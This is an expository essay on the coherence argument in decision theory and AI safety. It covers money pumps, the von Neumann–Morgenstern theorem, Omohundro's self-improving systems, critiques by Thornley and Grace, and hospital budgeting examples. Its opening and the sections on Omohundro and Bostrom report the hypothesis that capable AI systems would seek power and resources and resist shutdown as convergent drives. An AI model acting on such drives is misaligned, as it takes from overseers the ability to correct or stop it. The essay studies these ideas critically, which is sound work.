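# Does scarcity push AI systems towards a single utility function? The argument from resource efficiency

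## What the argument says and the terms it uses

The argument from resource efficiency, used in decision theory and AI safety, is that an agent that avoids waste will choose as though it were maximising one numerical score, whatever it wants. An agent here is anything that makes choices, such as a person, a firm, an animal or a computer program. The argument seems to have begun with Omohundro's *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007). AI safety researchers, who usually call it the coherence argument, care about it because of what they expect to follow from it. According to Thornley's *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), those who accept the argument typically go on to suggest that score-maximising AI systems would seek power and resources and would resist people who tried to shut them down.

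The reasoning has five steps:

1. Most goals need resources, which are things like money, time, energy or computing power that can serve many different goals.
2. Resources are limited, so whatever goes to one use is gone for the others.
3. An agent that wastes resources therefore fulfils its goals less than it could have.
4. A capable agent notices waste and removes it, or else a process that builds and selects agents keeps the less wasteful ones.
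5. If an agent's choices are free of waste, then one utility function, a rule that gives every outcome a number, fits them all.

If all five hold, capable agents will each choose as if they were maximising a single utility function, even if their goals are very different.

On step 1, Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, observes that most goals require physical and computational resources and that more resources usually allow better outcomes. Step 4 can happen in two ways. The agent may correct itself, changing its habits or code after it notices that it spent resources on something that left it no better off. Or it may be corrected from outside, as when programmers repair a system that wastes their money, a training procedure reinforces behaviour that scores better, or natural selection favours animals that waste less energy. According to Arbital's *Sufficiently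 optimized agents appear coherent*, an entry in an online reference work on AI alignment, nobody in this process has to care about rationality as such, as long as particular losses are visible enough for someone or something to correct them. The philosopher Adam Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, expects the pressure on advanced AI to come from human engineering, selection among rival systems, and the use of AI to improve AI.

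### Efficiency as a convergent instrumental goal

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues as a means. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Nick Bostrom (2012) calls an instrumental goal convergent if reaching it would raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations. The first on his list is self-preservation, which helps because an agent that continues to exist can keep pursuing its final goal, whatever that is.

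Bostrom includes efficiency under "technological perfection", which at its simplest means finding more efficient ways to turn given inputs into valued outputs. The goal is convergent because it is useful whatever the outputs are. A program that calculates digits of pi and a charity that buys mosquito nets will both achieve more with the same resources if they waste less. Omohundro adds that an agent has reason to look for improvements early, because it only has to discover and install a better method once to benefit for as long as it runs.

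Bostrom qualifies this in two ways. An agent has to weigh the gains from a new method against the effort and resources needed to obtain it, learn to use it and integrate it with what the agent already does. The gains also have to serve that agent's own goals. Mechanical looms made textile production more efficient, but the handloom weavers who opposed them may have had good instrumental reasons to do so. Bostrom also avoids Omohundro's word "drives" for such goals because it suggests an inner urge. Filing a tax return, for example, is a fairly convergent instrumental goal among modern humans, but hardly anyone feels a drive to do it.

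### Preferences, lotteries and utilities

The argument from resource efficiency to a utility function uses some terms from decision theory, and a small example can illustrate most of them. Mara has a free evening. Her first choice is to go to a concert, her second is to see a film, and her last is to stay at home.

A preference here is a disposition to choose. Mara prefers the concert to the film if she takes the concert when she can have either. Bales uses the word this way, as does Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, and this usage suits an argument about what agents will do rather than what they feel. In symbols, A ≻ B means that the agent prefers A to B, A ∼ B that it is indifferent between them, and A ≽ B that it ranks A at least as high as B.

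A utility function u gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. For Mara, let u(concert) = 10, u(film) = 6 and u(home) = 0. A lottery is an option that yields various outcomes with stated probabilities. Suppose the concert has sold out, and Mara can queue for returned tickets with a 50% chance of getting in. If she fails, the film will already have started and she will have to go home. To find the expected utility of a lottery L, multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results:

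EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Queueing has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. The film has an expected utility of 6, so Mara sees it. If the chance of a returned ticket were 70%, queueing would have an expected utility of 7 and she would queue. When the probabilities aren't stated, the agent uses its own degrees of belief instead.

A dominated strategy is a course of action that is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. Mara would be following one if she paid £12 for her cinema ticket when the next counter was selling the same seat for £10. She would see the same film but have £2 less. An observer who knows only that she would rather have the £2 than not can tell that she has lost something, without knowing how much she likes films or how she weighs films against money. Steps 3 to 5 concern this kind of waste, which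 is a useful starting point because we can recognise it without first assuming that the agent has a single score.

Mara's numbers carry more information than her ranking does. If she chose only between certainties, any numbers in the same order would give the same choices. Squaring hers, for instance, gives 100, 36 and 0, which keeps the concert above the film and the film above the sofa. But under the squared numbers, queueing at even odds has an expected utility of 50 against 36 for the film, so Mara would now queue. When there is risk, her choice also depends on how far the film lies along the scale from home to concert, which is six tenths of the way with the original numbers and just over a third with the squared ones.

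Economists call a utility function ordinal if only the order of its numbers matters and cardinal if the differences matter too. Even a cardinal function has an arbitrary zero and unit, as temperature scales do. Doubling Mara's original numbers and adding 3 gives 23, 15 and 3, but doesn't change any of her choices between lotteries.

### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Daniel Bernoulli proposed in the eighteenth century that people maximise expected utility. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern set out to derive this hypothesis from four conditions, or axioms, on an agent's preferences between lotteries. The HET Website's *The von Neumann-Morgenstern Expected Utility Theory* describes this as the main impact of their work. Below, pA + (1−p)C stands for the lottery that yields A with probability p and C otherwise, and p and q lie strictly between 0 and 1.

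- Completeness: whichever two lotteries one picks, at least one of A ≽ B and B ≽ A holds. Of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C. If Mara ranks the concert at least as high as the film, and the film at least as high as home, she ranks the concert at least as high as home.
- Continuity: if A ≻ B ≻ C, then there are probabilities p and q such that pA + (1−p)C ≻ B ≻ qA + (1−q)C. Mara will give up the film for a good enough chance of the concert, and will keep it if the chance is poor enough.
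- Independence: if A ≻ B, then pA + (1−p)C ≻ pB + (1−p)C for every C and every p. Suppose a coin toss may oblige Mara to have dinner with her aunt. If she prefers the film to staying at home, she also prefers "film on heads, aunt on tails" to "home on heads, aunt on tails".

The theorem is that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function u such that A ≽ B exactly when EU(A) ≥ EU(B). This function is unique except for the choice of zero and unit. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (Li, 2025) proves both existence and uniqueness in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check every step.

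One can construct the numbers from the agent's choices. The best outcome gets a utility of 1 and the worst gets 0. Any outcome in between gets a utility of p if the agent is indifferent between having it for certain and entering a lottery with probability p of the best outcome and 1 − p of the worst. The axioms guarantee that there is exactly one such p for each outcome. For Mara, queueing with a 60% chance of success is as good as the film, so the film gets 0.6.

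Independence then lets us replace the film with its equivalent lottery wherever it appears. For Mara, an even chance of the concert or the film is as good as a 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8 chance of the concert, with staying at home otherwise. The same method reduces every lottery to a chance of the best outcome, with the worst outcome otherwise. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, so an agent that always chooses the lottery with the larger chance maximises expected utility.

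Thornley points out that nothing in the axioms or the theorem concerns waste. Step 5 therefore needs a further argument to show that an agent that never loses anything needlessly also satisfies the axioms' four conditions on its preferences. The usual one is a money-pump argument. A money pump is a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves it with less than it could have kept. For each axiom, defenders of the argument try to show that an agent that violated it would accept such a series. If they succeed, an agent that avoids such losses must satisfy the axiom.

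Bales divides the argument that avoiding losses leads to maximising expected utility into premises. "Exploitability" is the premise that, for every axiom of expected utility theory, there is an argument that agents who violate it can be exploited for a loss. "Avoidance" is the premise that advanced AI will not be open to such losses. Bales adds "informativeness", the premise that knowing an AI system to be an expected utility maximiser would help predict what it will do. Thornley denies that any theorem links avoiding losses to maximising expected utility.

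### How strong a conclusion?

People who accept some form of the argument draw different conclusions from it. The strongest is that a sufficiently capable agent must be coherent, meaning that one utility function over a stated kind of outcome describes its choices. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a 2008 lecture, argues that an agent must behave as if it maximises expected utility, or it can lose resources without any benefit, by its own values, that makes up for the loss.

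A more modest conclusion is that capable agents are under some pressure to become coherent, but will not necessarily become so. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021), written mainly by Katja Grace, lists roughly what has to be true before such pressure changes an agent from within. The agent must be able to detect the inconsistency, which is hard if it lies in a logical relation among many preferences. The realistic chance of loss must be large enough to be worth attention. The agent must treat the loss as a reason to become consistent, rather than infer that losing money is good because each exchange along the way was good. It must also be able to change its own preferences. Grace allows that the pressure may often be too weak to matter. Bales similarly concludes that AI systems come closer to maximising expected utility than they otherwise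 would have, chiefly in situations they are likely to meet and where exploitation is a serious risk.

Another version of the argument concerns whether agents appear coherent to observers. Perfect coherence takes more computation than any real agent has, so some lapses remain. In an example from Arbital, someone asks a system how probable a mathematical claim A is, and then how probable it is that A and a second claim B are both true. B is a useful step towards proving A, so hearing it makes A look likelier, and the system gives the second question the higher probability, although two claims together can never be more probable than either one alone. This version holds that humans will not be able to predict any large lapse of this sort in advance, because a more capable agent would need few resources to find and remove any lapse simple enough for a human to foresee. Such an agent will look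 coherent to less capable observers, and they may as well reason about it as if it were, since they have no particular error to predict.

### A score inside the agent, or a description of its behaviour

None of these conclusions establishes what happens inside the agent. A program might store a number for every outcome, multiply the numbers by probabilities and pick the option with the highest total. A quite different process might also produce choices that fit that calculation. Mara has probably never thought of the figure 0.6, but a friend who watched her join the queue or walk past it on enough evenings could work it out.

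Bales adopts the weaker, "as if" reading on the grounds that the difference does not matter for predicting behaviour. Yudkowsky (2019), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, likewise says that utility is not a separate thing that an agent should pursue instead of what it already wants. One could pick anything the agent values, such as the joy of watching a cat chase a laser pointer for ten seconds, and measure the value of everything else in units of it. Omohundro makes the stronger prediction that self-improving systems will come to represent their utility functions explicitly, because a system that expects its later versions to rewrite themselves must make its present goals clear for those versions to keep serving them.

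## Omohundro's self-improving machine and the cost of circular preferences

Steve Omohundro is a computer scientist whose company, Self-Aware Systems, was working in 2007 on software that could rewrite itself. That September he spoke at the Singularity Summit, a conference in San Francisco, about self-improving systems, which understand their own behaviour and can change themselves to do better. In the *Transcript of Singularity Summit Talk*, he argues that such systems become more predictable as they improve, even though people who understand the first version may not understand the tenth. In his account, a self-improving system will remove its irrationalities until it behaves like the rational agent of economics textbooks, which maximises expected utility, whether it begins as a neural network, a theorem-prover or something else.

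The classic derivations of expected utility, including von Neumann and Morgenstern's, start from axioms. Omohundro thought this was a weak starting point, because it is hard to show that a program with a complicated history will obey any particular list of axioms. He argued instead that a program that violates them wastes resources, and that a program able to rewrite itself will try to stop the waste.

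### Vulnerabilities and how systems lose them

Every computation and every physical task uses some of four basic resources: space, time, matter and free energy (energy that can do useful work). Omohundro calls anything that uses these up for no benefit a vulnerability. He explains in his *Stanford Computer Systems Colloquium Talk* (2007) that the system's own values determine what counts as a benefit. For example, spending all its electricity on chess is not a vulnerability for a machine that cares only about chess.

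The paper behind the Summit talk lists four drives that Omohundro expects in self-improving systems: efficiency, self-preservation, resource acquisition, and creativity. The efficiency drive yields the resource balance principle, a rule for dividing resources among a system's parts. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he extends the claim to sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design and defines a drive as a tendency that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts it.

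Animals have vulnerabilities too. A male bird once mistook its reflection in the shiny bumper of Omohundro's car for a rival and attacked it for hours, returning every day for a month. Omohundro argues that if the bird's ancestors had lived among such bumpers, males that ignored them would have left more offspring. Since they hadn't, natural selection had never acted on the weakness. He likewise expects humans to be quite rational in situations that were common during their evolution and less so elsewhere. A self-improving system could instead examine its own design, work out how a shiny bumper would affect it, and change its code before it met one. Omohundro adds that removing the weakness must not use too many resources.

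The bird is an imperfect example, because there was nothing wrong with its preferences. It wanted to keep rivals out of its territory and mistook its reflection in a bumper for a rival. A system with a flawless utility function would make the same mistake if it saw badly. Natural selection also doesn't reliably remove weaknesses that other species exploit. Smith (2008), in *Utility, social utility, democracy, and altruistic and moral behavior from unexploitability*, gives the example of orchids whose flowers are shaped like female wasps. Male wasps try to mate with the flowers and pollinate them in the process.

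### A driver who goes in circles

The simplest vulnerability in the preferences themselves is circularity. Omohundro imagines someone who prefers San Francisco to Palo Alto, Berkeley to San Francisco, and Palo Alto to Berkeley. Suppose each drive takes an hour and costs $10 in petrol, the driver starts with $300, and he thinks each move is worth the time and money.

| Hours driven | Place | Money left | Next move |
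|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Palo Alto | $300 | Pays $10 to be in San Francisco |
| 1 | San Francisco | $290 | Pays $10 to be in Berkeley |
| 2 | Berkeley | $280 | Pays $10 to be in Palo Alto |
| 3 | Palo Alto | $270 | Pays $10 to be in San Francisco |

After three hours he is back where he started with $30 less. He has followed a dominated strategy, since he could have stayed in Palo Alto and kept the money. If he carries on, he will run out of money after ten laps, or thirty hours, without anyone having cheated him.

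If being in the next city is worth only $5 to the driver and the petrol costs more than that, he stays in Palo Alto, keeps his circular preferences and loses nothing. But someone selling lifts could charge him $4 a trip and keep him moving. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, assumes that anyone who prefers X to Y will also prefer some slightly worse version of X to Y, so there is always such a price. An exploiter can look for that price, whereas petrol may happen to cost too much for the driver to make the trips and lose money.

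An observer could also wrongly conclude that the driver's preferences are circular. In *Consistencies as meta-preferences*, Stuart Armstrong points out that someone who lives in Berkeley, works in San Francisco and likes to spend weekends in San Jose has good reason to keep travelling between them. This person wants an office in the morning and a bed at night, so a description of the options has to include when and why they would be in each place.

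But if any difference can make two options distinct, no behaviour will count as circular. The driver might, for example, prefer "Palo Alto after a lap" to "Palo Alto before a lap". Gustafsson proposes treating two outcomes as the same whenever rationality requires an agent to be indifferent between them. This requires a judgement about which differences an agent may reasonably care about, and we can't get that from how much the driver spends on petrol.

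### From no cycles to a ranking

Suppose the driver does have circular preferences and gets rid of them. As long as the number of options is finite, he can now put them all in a list that agrees with every preference he has left. The proof has four steps:

1. Start with any option. If the agent prefers another option to it, move to that one, and keep going in this way. Without cycles you never return to an earlier option, and there are only finitely many, so you must eventually reach an option to which the agent prefers nothing.
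2. Write that option at the top of the list and set it aside. The remaining options have no cycles either, so repeat step 1 with them to find the second entry. Continue until every option is on the list.
3. Now suppose that the agent prefers A to B. B could not go on the list while A was still waiting, because there was something the agent preferred to it. So A is higher on the list than B.
4. Give the bottom option the number 1, the next one up the number 2, and so on. Whenever A ≻ B, we have u(A) > u(B).

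With a cycle, no such numbers exist. San Francisco's number would have to be higher than Palo Alto's, Berkeley's higher than San Francisco's, and Palo Alto's higher than Berkeley's, which would make Palo Alto's number higher than itself.

If the driver gives up his preference for Palo Alto over Berkeley, the list is Berkeley (3), San Francisco (2), Palo Alto (1). He drives to Berkeley and stays there. But he could have broken the cycle by giving up a different preference. As Yudkowsky notes in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, three options can be ordered consistently in at least six ways, and any of them would stop the waste.

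These numbers are only ordinal, so 100, 2 and 1 would do just as well as 3, 2 and 1. We can't use them to predict whether the driver would give up San Francisco for an even chance of Berkeley or Palo Alto.

The list may contain comparisons that the agent never made. If the driver prefers Berkeley to Palo Alto and has no view about San Francisco, San Francisco can go at the top, in the middle or at the bottom, and all three lists fit the driver's preference.

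### The money pump and the value of foresight

In an older version of the argument, someone else gains what the agent loses. The philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes and the logician J. C. C. McKinsey published it in 1955, and Gustafsson retells it with a corrupt dean. The dean has offered a candidate a full professorship at $5,000. The candidate would rather be an assistant professor at $6,000, which pays much better. He prefers an associate professorship at $5,500 to the assistant professorship, because it is more prestigious for only a little less money, and he prefers the full professorship to the associate one for the same reason. For a bribe of $20 each time, the dean lets him swap from full to assistant, from assistant to associate, and from associate back to full. The candidate now has his original contract and $60 less, and the dean can offer him the same swaps again.

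This candidate considers each swap as though it were the last. Suppose instead he knows that there will be exactly three offers and that a refusal ends the trading. He can then reason backwards:

- At the third offer, he would pay to go from associate to full professor.
- Accepting the second offer therefore means ending up as a full professor who is $60 poorer. He would rather remain an assistant professor, so he would refuse.
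- Accepting the first offer therefore means ending up as an assistant professor, which he prefers to his original contract. So he accepts.

He pays $20 once for a job he likes better, and the money pump stops. The same reasoning would have led him to refuse the first offer if the dean had planned four.

Gustafsson replies by changing the order of the offers. The candidate again holds the full professorship, but the dean now begins by asking for $20 to let him leave with it. If he refuses, the dean will offer him the associate professorship in exchange, and if he refuses that, the assistant professorship. The candidate foresees that he would accept the last offer, because he prefers being an assistant to being a full professor. He would therefore accept the second, because he prefers associate to assistant. So he pays the $20 at once, because he prefers the full professorship, even at that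 price, to the associate professorship. He pays because he looks ahead, although he could have kept his contract for nothing by refusing all three offers.

This version also avoids a familiar problem with reasoning backwards, which can require an agent to trust itself to choose well even after choosing foolishly. Here the sensible choice ends the trading immediately, so the candidate only has to trust himself at points he could reach without a mistake. Gustafsson extends the series so that the candidate pays more than $1,000,000, as long as small changes in his wealth don't alter how he ranks the jobs.

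The candidate could still escape by resolving at the start to refuse everything and sticking to it. Gustafsson assumes that the candidate's choice at each point depends only on what can still happen from there, and later in the book defends this assumption against the objection that agents can be resolute.

Another difference is that Gustafsson wants to prove that circular preferences are irrational, so one possible situation is enough, however unlikely. Omohundro wants to predict what machines will do, so it matters how often someone like the dean turns up and how much he takes. Armstrong, Sotala and Ó hÉigeartaigh observe in *AI prediction case study 5* that people fall for extended warranties and marketing gimmicks but don't generally lose money repeatedly to the same blatant trick. If an AI system could limit its losses as well as people do, it would be under little pressure to perfect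 its preferences.

### Has the driver any reason to change?

Omohundro expects a system that finds a vulnerability in itself to want to remove it. Katja Grace asks why it should. The lap round the Bay looks like a loss when we compare Palo Alto with $270 to Palo Alto with $300. But the driver also preferred each stop to the one before, even after paying for petrol, so by those preferences the lap was worth making. His three preferences about cities and his preference for more money form a cycle. Giving up any one of the four would break the cycle, so it is unclear why he should keep the preference for money and drop one of the others.

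Grace makes the problem worse with another example. An agent is indifferent between an apple and $1, and also between an apple and $2. It will buy an apple for $2 and then sell it for $1 without ever thinking itself worse off. If it repeats this, any sum of money becomes as good to it as any other, and so does anything money can buy. By its own standards, becoming less consistent would then be as reasonable as becoming more consistent. Grace grants that slightly inconsistent people don't seem to be indifferent between everything, and that people seem to become more consistent with time. She asks what pushes them in that direction, and whether it would also push an AI system.

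Yudkowsky answers in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* that an agent with a circular preference gives up other things it wants, without benefiting anyone else. The driver could have spent his three hours and $30 on dinner with a friend. This is persuasive if he compares whole evenings, since an evening in Palo Alto with dinner is plainly better for him than one that ends there after three hours on the motorway. It is less persuasive if he only ever compares the next drive with staying put, because he has already judged that drive to be worth more than anything else he could do with the hour and $10. Yudkowsky's answer therefore works for agents that compare whole plans, but having a circular preference doesn't make an agent compare them.

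Grace herself thinks there is some pressure, and *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (Grace, 2021) argues against people who deny that coherence arguments give any reason to expect AI systems to pursue goals consistently. The AI Impacts page uses an example to show how small the change might be. A creature that always values red balls at twelve times as much as blue ones is very similar to one that values them inconsistently, only a little less wasteful. Her question also matters less when someone else corrects the system. If a self-driving taxi kept circling the Bay without passengers, its owners would fix it because of the fuel bill, whether or not the taxi itself preferred to change.

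Armstrong and his co-authors suggest why a system might leave its own inconsistencies alone. An expected utility maximiser will sacrifice anything its utility function omits for the smallest gain in what the function includes. A system that isn't sure it can write down everything it values might permanently lose some of it by becoming such a maximiser, and its later improvements would make this worse. It might reasonably accept small losses from its inconsistencies instead. In a November 2007 talk, Omohundro argued that representing preferences as a utility function requires little of a system and removes any possibility of circular preferences. But the possible loss of values that Armstrong and his co-authors describe is separate from any computational burden.

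### What the proof leaves out

Omohundro gave a formal proof in the appendix to the 2007 paper. In Smith's summary, the proof first rules out circular preferences and then deals with lotteries. Suppose an agent will pay more for a lottery than the probability-weighted average of what it would pay for the prizes. A bookmaker can sell it the lottery, wait for the result and buy back the prize, making a profit on average. Smith admires the proof for needing hardly any axioms, though he notes that it assumes something like money, which agents will pay to reach better states.

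The second part of this proof starts from the prices the agent puts on the prizes, but the first part hasn't established that the agent has any. If an agent has no circular preferences, some ranking of the prizes fits the preferences it has. But that ranking may include comparisons the agent never made, and a prize's position in it doesn't determine a price.

In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley argues that Omohundro ignores the completeness axiom and so mistakes the absence of cycles for transitivity. Smith's summary also treats the two as the same. A variation on one of Gustafsson's examples shows the difference. A coffee drinker can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, and is indifferent in both cases. But he can tell one lump from three, and prefers three. This is his only strict preference, so there is no cycle. Transitivity still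 fails, because he ranks one lump as high as two, and two as high as three, but one lower than three. Gustafsson has a separate money pump for transitivity, but it assumes completeness.

A commenter on Thornley's essay replied with a short theorem. Let m(x, y) be the amount an agent would pay to move from x to y, which is negative if someone would have to pay the agent. If no round trip has a positive total, nobody can pump money out of the agent. So if the driver would pay $10 to go from Palo Alto to San Francisco and another $10 to go on to Berkeley, he must demand at least $20 to return to Palo Alto to avoid being pumped. The commenter acknowledged that the theorem assumes completeness, since m gives an amount for every pair of places. Thornley accepted the theorem but answered that avoiding money pumps of this kind only rules out cycles, which is a much weaker requirement than maximising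 expected utility.

Thornley's second criticism is that Omohundro ignores continuity. Imagine a machine that always chooses the lottery with the lowest chance of its own destruction, and breaks ties by choosing the one with the most money on average. It can compare any two lotteries, and its preferences never go in circles, but no utility function describes them. Any such function would have to value $2 more than $1 by some amount, so a small enough chance of destruction would be worth accepting for the extra dollar, and this machine never accepts it. Even Gustafsson, who tries to defend all the axioms, finds only "almost a money-pump argument" for continuity. Omohundro says that his argument about lotteries simplifies a 1987 argument by the economist Jerry Green, but Thornley points out that Green assumes every von Neumann–Morgenstern axiom except independence, including continuity.

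Omohundro defended completeness in the November 2007 talk. He acknowledged that the theorem requires an agent to be able to compare all possible outcomes, and thought this reasonable because a system might have to choose between any two of them: "It has to make a choice!" Thornley's objection is that an agent can choose without ranking the options. Suppose the driver has no preference between San Francisco and Berkeley, and someone offers him a dollar to go to San Francisco. If he had been exactly indifferent, he would now prefer San Francisco. If he still has no preference, he has a preferential gap. He can toss a coin to decide, but choosing a city that way doesn't show that he ranks it at least as high as the other.

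## A hospital with a fixed budget and the price it puts on a life

An agent that divides one budget among many purchases, and wastes none of it, will act as though it had put a price on each of the things it is choosing between, whereas a driver who gives up his circular preferences only has to rank three cities. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* illustrates this with Robert, a hospital administrator whom Yudkowsky took from a psychology experiment of 2000. The subjects read that Robert could spend $1,000,000 on a liver transplant for Johnny, a five-year-old, or on other things the hospital needed. Most of them became angry with Robert for even considering the question.

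But the other things might include equipment that also saves lives. Yudkowsky gives Robert a budget of $100,000,000 and a long list of options, including these three:

| Option | Cost | Lives saved | Cost per life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training nurses to insert central lines (tubes into large veins) hygienically | $10,000 | 100 | $100 |
| A dialysis machine | $100,000 | 3 | $33,333 |
| A liver for Johnny | $1,000,000 | 1 | $1,000,000 |

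Yudkowsky assumes that Robert cares only about how many lives he saves. Suppose Robert spends $1,000,000 on the liver, which saves one life, and turns down ten purchases like the dialysis machine. Those ten would also have cost $1,000,000 in total and would have saved 30 lives, so his choice saves 29 fewer lives. We can call this a dominated strategy without deciding what a life is worth in dollars, because both plans cost the same.

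### Where the price comes from

Suppose for now that Robert can buy any fraction of an option. If he is funding one option while another would save more lives per dollar, he can save more lives by moving a dollar from the first to the second. When no such move is left, everything he funds saves at least as many lives per dollar as anything he turns down. There is then some number λ (lambda) such that Robert buys everything that saves more than λ lives per dollar and nothing that saves less.

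Lagrange's method, a standard way to maximise something under a constraint, gives the same rule. Let option i cost cᵢ dollars and save vᵢ lives, and let xᵢ be the fraction of it that Robert buys, from 0 to 1. He wants to save as many lives as possible without spending more than his budget B. The method replaces the budget limit with a charge of λ lives for every dollar he spends, so he now maximises

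(v₁ − λc₁)x₁ + (v₂ − λc₂)x₂ + … + (vₙ − λcₙ)xₙ

Robert can judge each option separately. If vᵢ is greater than λcᵢ, he buys all of option i, and if vᵢ is smaller, he buys none. If the two are equal, he can buy any fraction of it. He overspends if λ is too low and has money left if it is too high, so he adjusts λ until he spends exactly B.

No other affordable plan can then save more lives. Robert's plan has the highest possible total of lives minus charges. Any plan that costs no more than B has charges no higher than his, so if it saved more lives, its total would be higher than his, which is impossible.

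The Lagrange multiplier λ is the number of lives that one more dollar would save. Its inverse, 1/λ, is a price in dollars per life. If Robert's money runs out while there are still dialysis machines to buy, another $100,000 would save three lives, so his price is $33,333.

Sometimes more than one price fits the same choices. In Yudkowsky's example, Robert accepts every option that costs less than $500,000 per life and rejects every option above $600,000. No option falls in between, so $510,000 and $590,000 describe his choices equally well. His choices will imply a price even if he thinks it taboo to put a figure on a life and simply moves money around until he can't see how to save anyone else.

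### Purchases too large to divide

A hospital can't buy half an operating theatre, so Robert sometimes has to pass up an option that costs less per life than one he buys. In one of Yudkowsky's examples, an option would save 100,000 lives for $200,000,000, or $2,000 per life, but it costs twice Robert's budget. In another, Robert has $4,000,000 left and can't afford to save 15 lives for $5,000,000, so he saves 8 lives for $4,000,000 instead. Yudkowsky says Robert is still acting like someone with a consistent price of $500,000 per life who buys the best options he can afford.

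When items are large, sometimes no single price per life can explain the choice that saves the most lives. Suppose Robert has $10,000,000 and three options. A scanner costs $6,000,000 and saves 13 lives, at about $462,000 each. Two operating theatres cost $5,000,000 each and save 10 lives each, at $500,000 per life. The theatres together save 20 lives, while the scanner saves 13 and leaves $4,000,000, which is too little for a theatre. To save the most lives, Robert must reject the scanner, although he can afford it and it saves lives more cheaply. Any price high enough to justify the theatres would also justify the scanner.

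Robert could still follow the simple rule, buying items in order of cost per life saved, lowest first, and stopping at the first one he can't afford. He would fall short of the best plan by less than the number of lives that item would have saved. Here he would buy the scanner, stop at the first theatre, which would have saved 10 lives, and fall 7 lives short. If he stopped at a dialysis machine, he would fall short by fewer than three lives out of everyone he saved with $100,000,000.

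### The resource balance principle

Omohundro applies the same reasoning to the design of bodies and machines. Imagine dividing the space in a human chest between the heart and the lungs. A bigger heart pumps blood better, and bigger lungs do their own job better. If a little extra space would do more good in the heart than in the lungs, the designer should take it from the lungs. At the best design, the last bit of space does equal good in both. This is his resource balance principle. If U is the utility of the whole design and r₁ to rₙ are the amounts of one resource that go to its parts, the principle is

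∂U/∂r₁ = ∂U/∂r₂ = … = ∂U/∂rₙ = λ

Each term is the extra utility from giving that part a little more of the resource. The terms again all equal the Lagrange multiplier, which here is the marginal utility of the resource.

A hospital can illustrate this too. Suppose x million dollars of screening saves 6√x lives and y million dollars of ambulances saves 8√y, so that each extra million does less good than the one before. The next million saves about 3/√x lives in screening and 4/√y in ambulances. The hospital should choose x and y so that these are equal:

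| Budget | Screening | Ambulances | Lives saved | Price of a life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | $36 million | $64 million | 36 + 64 = 100 | $2 million |
| $400 million | $144 million | $256 million | 72 + 128 = 200 | $4 million |

If the smaller hospital divided its money equally, it would save about 99 people instead of 100. The larger hospital puts twice the price on a life, though both administrators want only to save as many people as they can. The price depends on the budget and the available options as well as on what the administrator wants, so it doesn't measure how much the administrator cares about patients.

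Omohundro expects a self-improving system to rebalance itself in this way early on. It would decide how to divide its hardware between memory and processing, and how much code to devote to each purpose. It would also ration its memories. If it once met a tiger and learned something that could save its life, it would keep that memory in full. It would compress or merge less useful memories, and forget those that would never help it make a decision.

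However, a division with equal marginal benefits isn't always the best one. If x units of a resource produced x² units of benefit in one part and y units produced y² in another, splitting 100 units equally would give equal marginal benefits and a total benefit of 5,000, while putting everything in one part would give 10,000. When returns diminish, the best division does equalize marginal benefits, except that a part that gets nothing may have a lower marginal benefit than the others.

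Omohundro states his principle in terms of expected utility, so it describes how an agent that already has a utility function should spend its resources, but gives no reason to think that an agent has one. Robert also started with a single score, the number of lives saved, and avoiding waste only gave him an exchange rate between money and lives. To see whether avoiding waste can produce the score itself, we need an agent that wants more than one kind of thing.

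### Two kinds of benefit

Suppose Robert thinks that saving one ten-year-old is worth as much as saving five seventy-year-olds. He moves $100,000 from a programme that would save eight older people to one that saves two children. He saves six fewer people, but by his values he has done better, so counting lives no longer shows whether he is wasting money.

Yudkowsky changes the subject to fruit at this point. Alice has 8 apples and 1 orange, and makes three trades:

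| Trade | Apples afterwards | Oranges afterwards | Apples per orange |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives 8 apples for 2 oranges | 0 | 3 | 4 |
| Gives 1 orange for 2 apples | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gives 1 orange for 3 apples | 5 | 1 | 3 |

She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, and would have had three more apples if she had not traded. No single exchange rate explains both trades, because the first makes sense only if an orange is worth at least four apples, and the second only if it is worth at most two.

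This counts as a loss only if Alice would rather have more fruit than less. If her apples were rotting and she had to pay someone to take them away, she might be glad to have fewer. But if more fruit is always better, she can't defend her trades by saying that her exchange rate depends on how much fruit she has, even though someone with eight apples may reasonably give up more of them for an orange than someone with two. If each trade was an improvement to her, she prefers three oranges to her original fruit, two of each to three oranges, and five apples and an orange to two of each. Because she prefers more fruit, she also prefers her original fruit to what she ended with, so her preferences are circular, like the driver's.

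The same thing can happen in a hospital. In one department, Robert might give up eight older people to save two children. In another, he might twice give up one child to save two older people. Overall, he would save as many children as before but four fewer older people. He could have saved those four by making none of these trades.

### The line that touches the best plan

Alice's example shows that inconsistent rates can lead to waste. But the argument from efficiency depends on the claim that an agent that wastes nothing must have a consistent rate. We can check this with a drawing.

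We can plot each plan Robert could carry out as a point, with the number of children he saves (a) on the horizontal axis and the number of older people he saves (b) on the vertical axis. Suppose he can carry out any plan for which a² + b² ≤ 10,000. These plans fill a quarter of a disc with a radius of 100. The Pareto-efficient ones lie on the curved edge, where he can't save more of one group without saving fewer of the other. One of them is (60, 80).

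The straight line 6a + 8b = 1,000, called a supporting line, touches the disc at (60, 80), and all the other plans lie below it. If Robert scored each child at 6 and each older person at 8, he would choose (60, 80), because it scores 1,000 and every other plan scores less. The weights also give his exchange rate near this point, where saving one more child means saving about 6/8, or 0.75, fewer older people.

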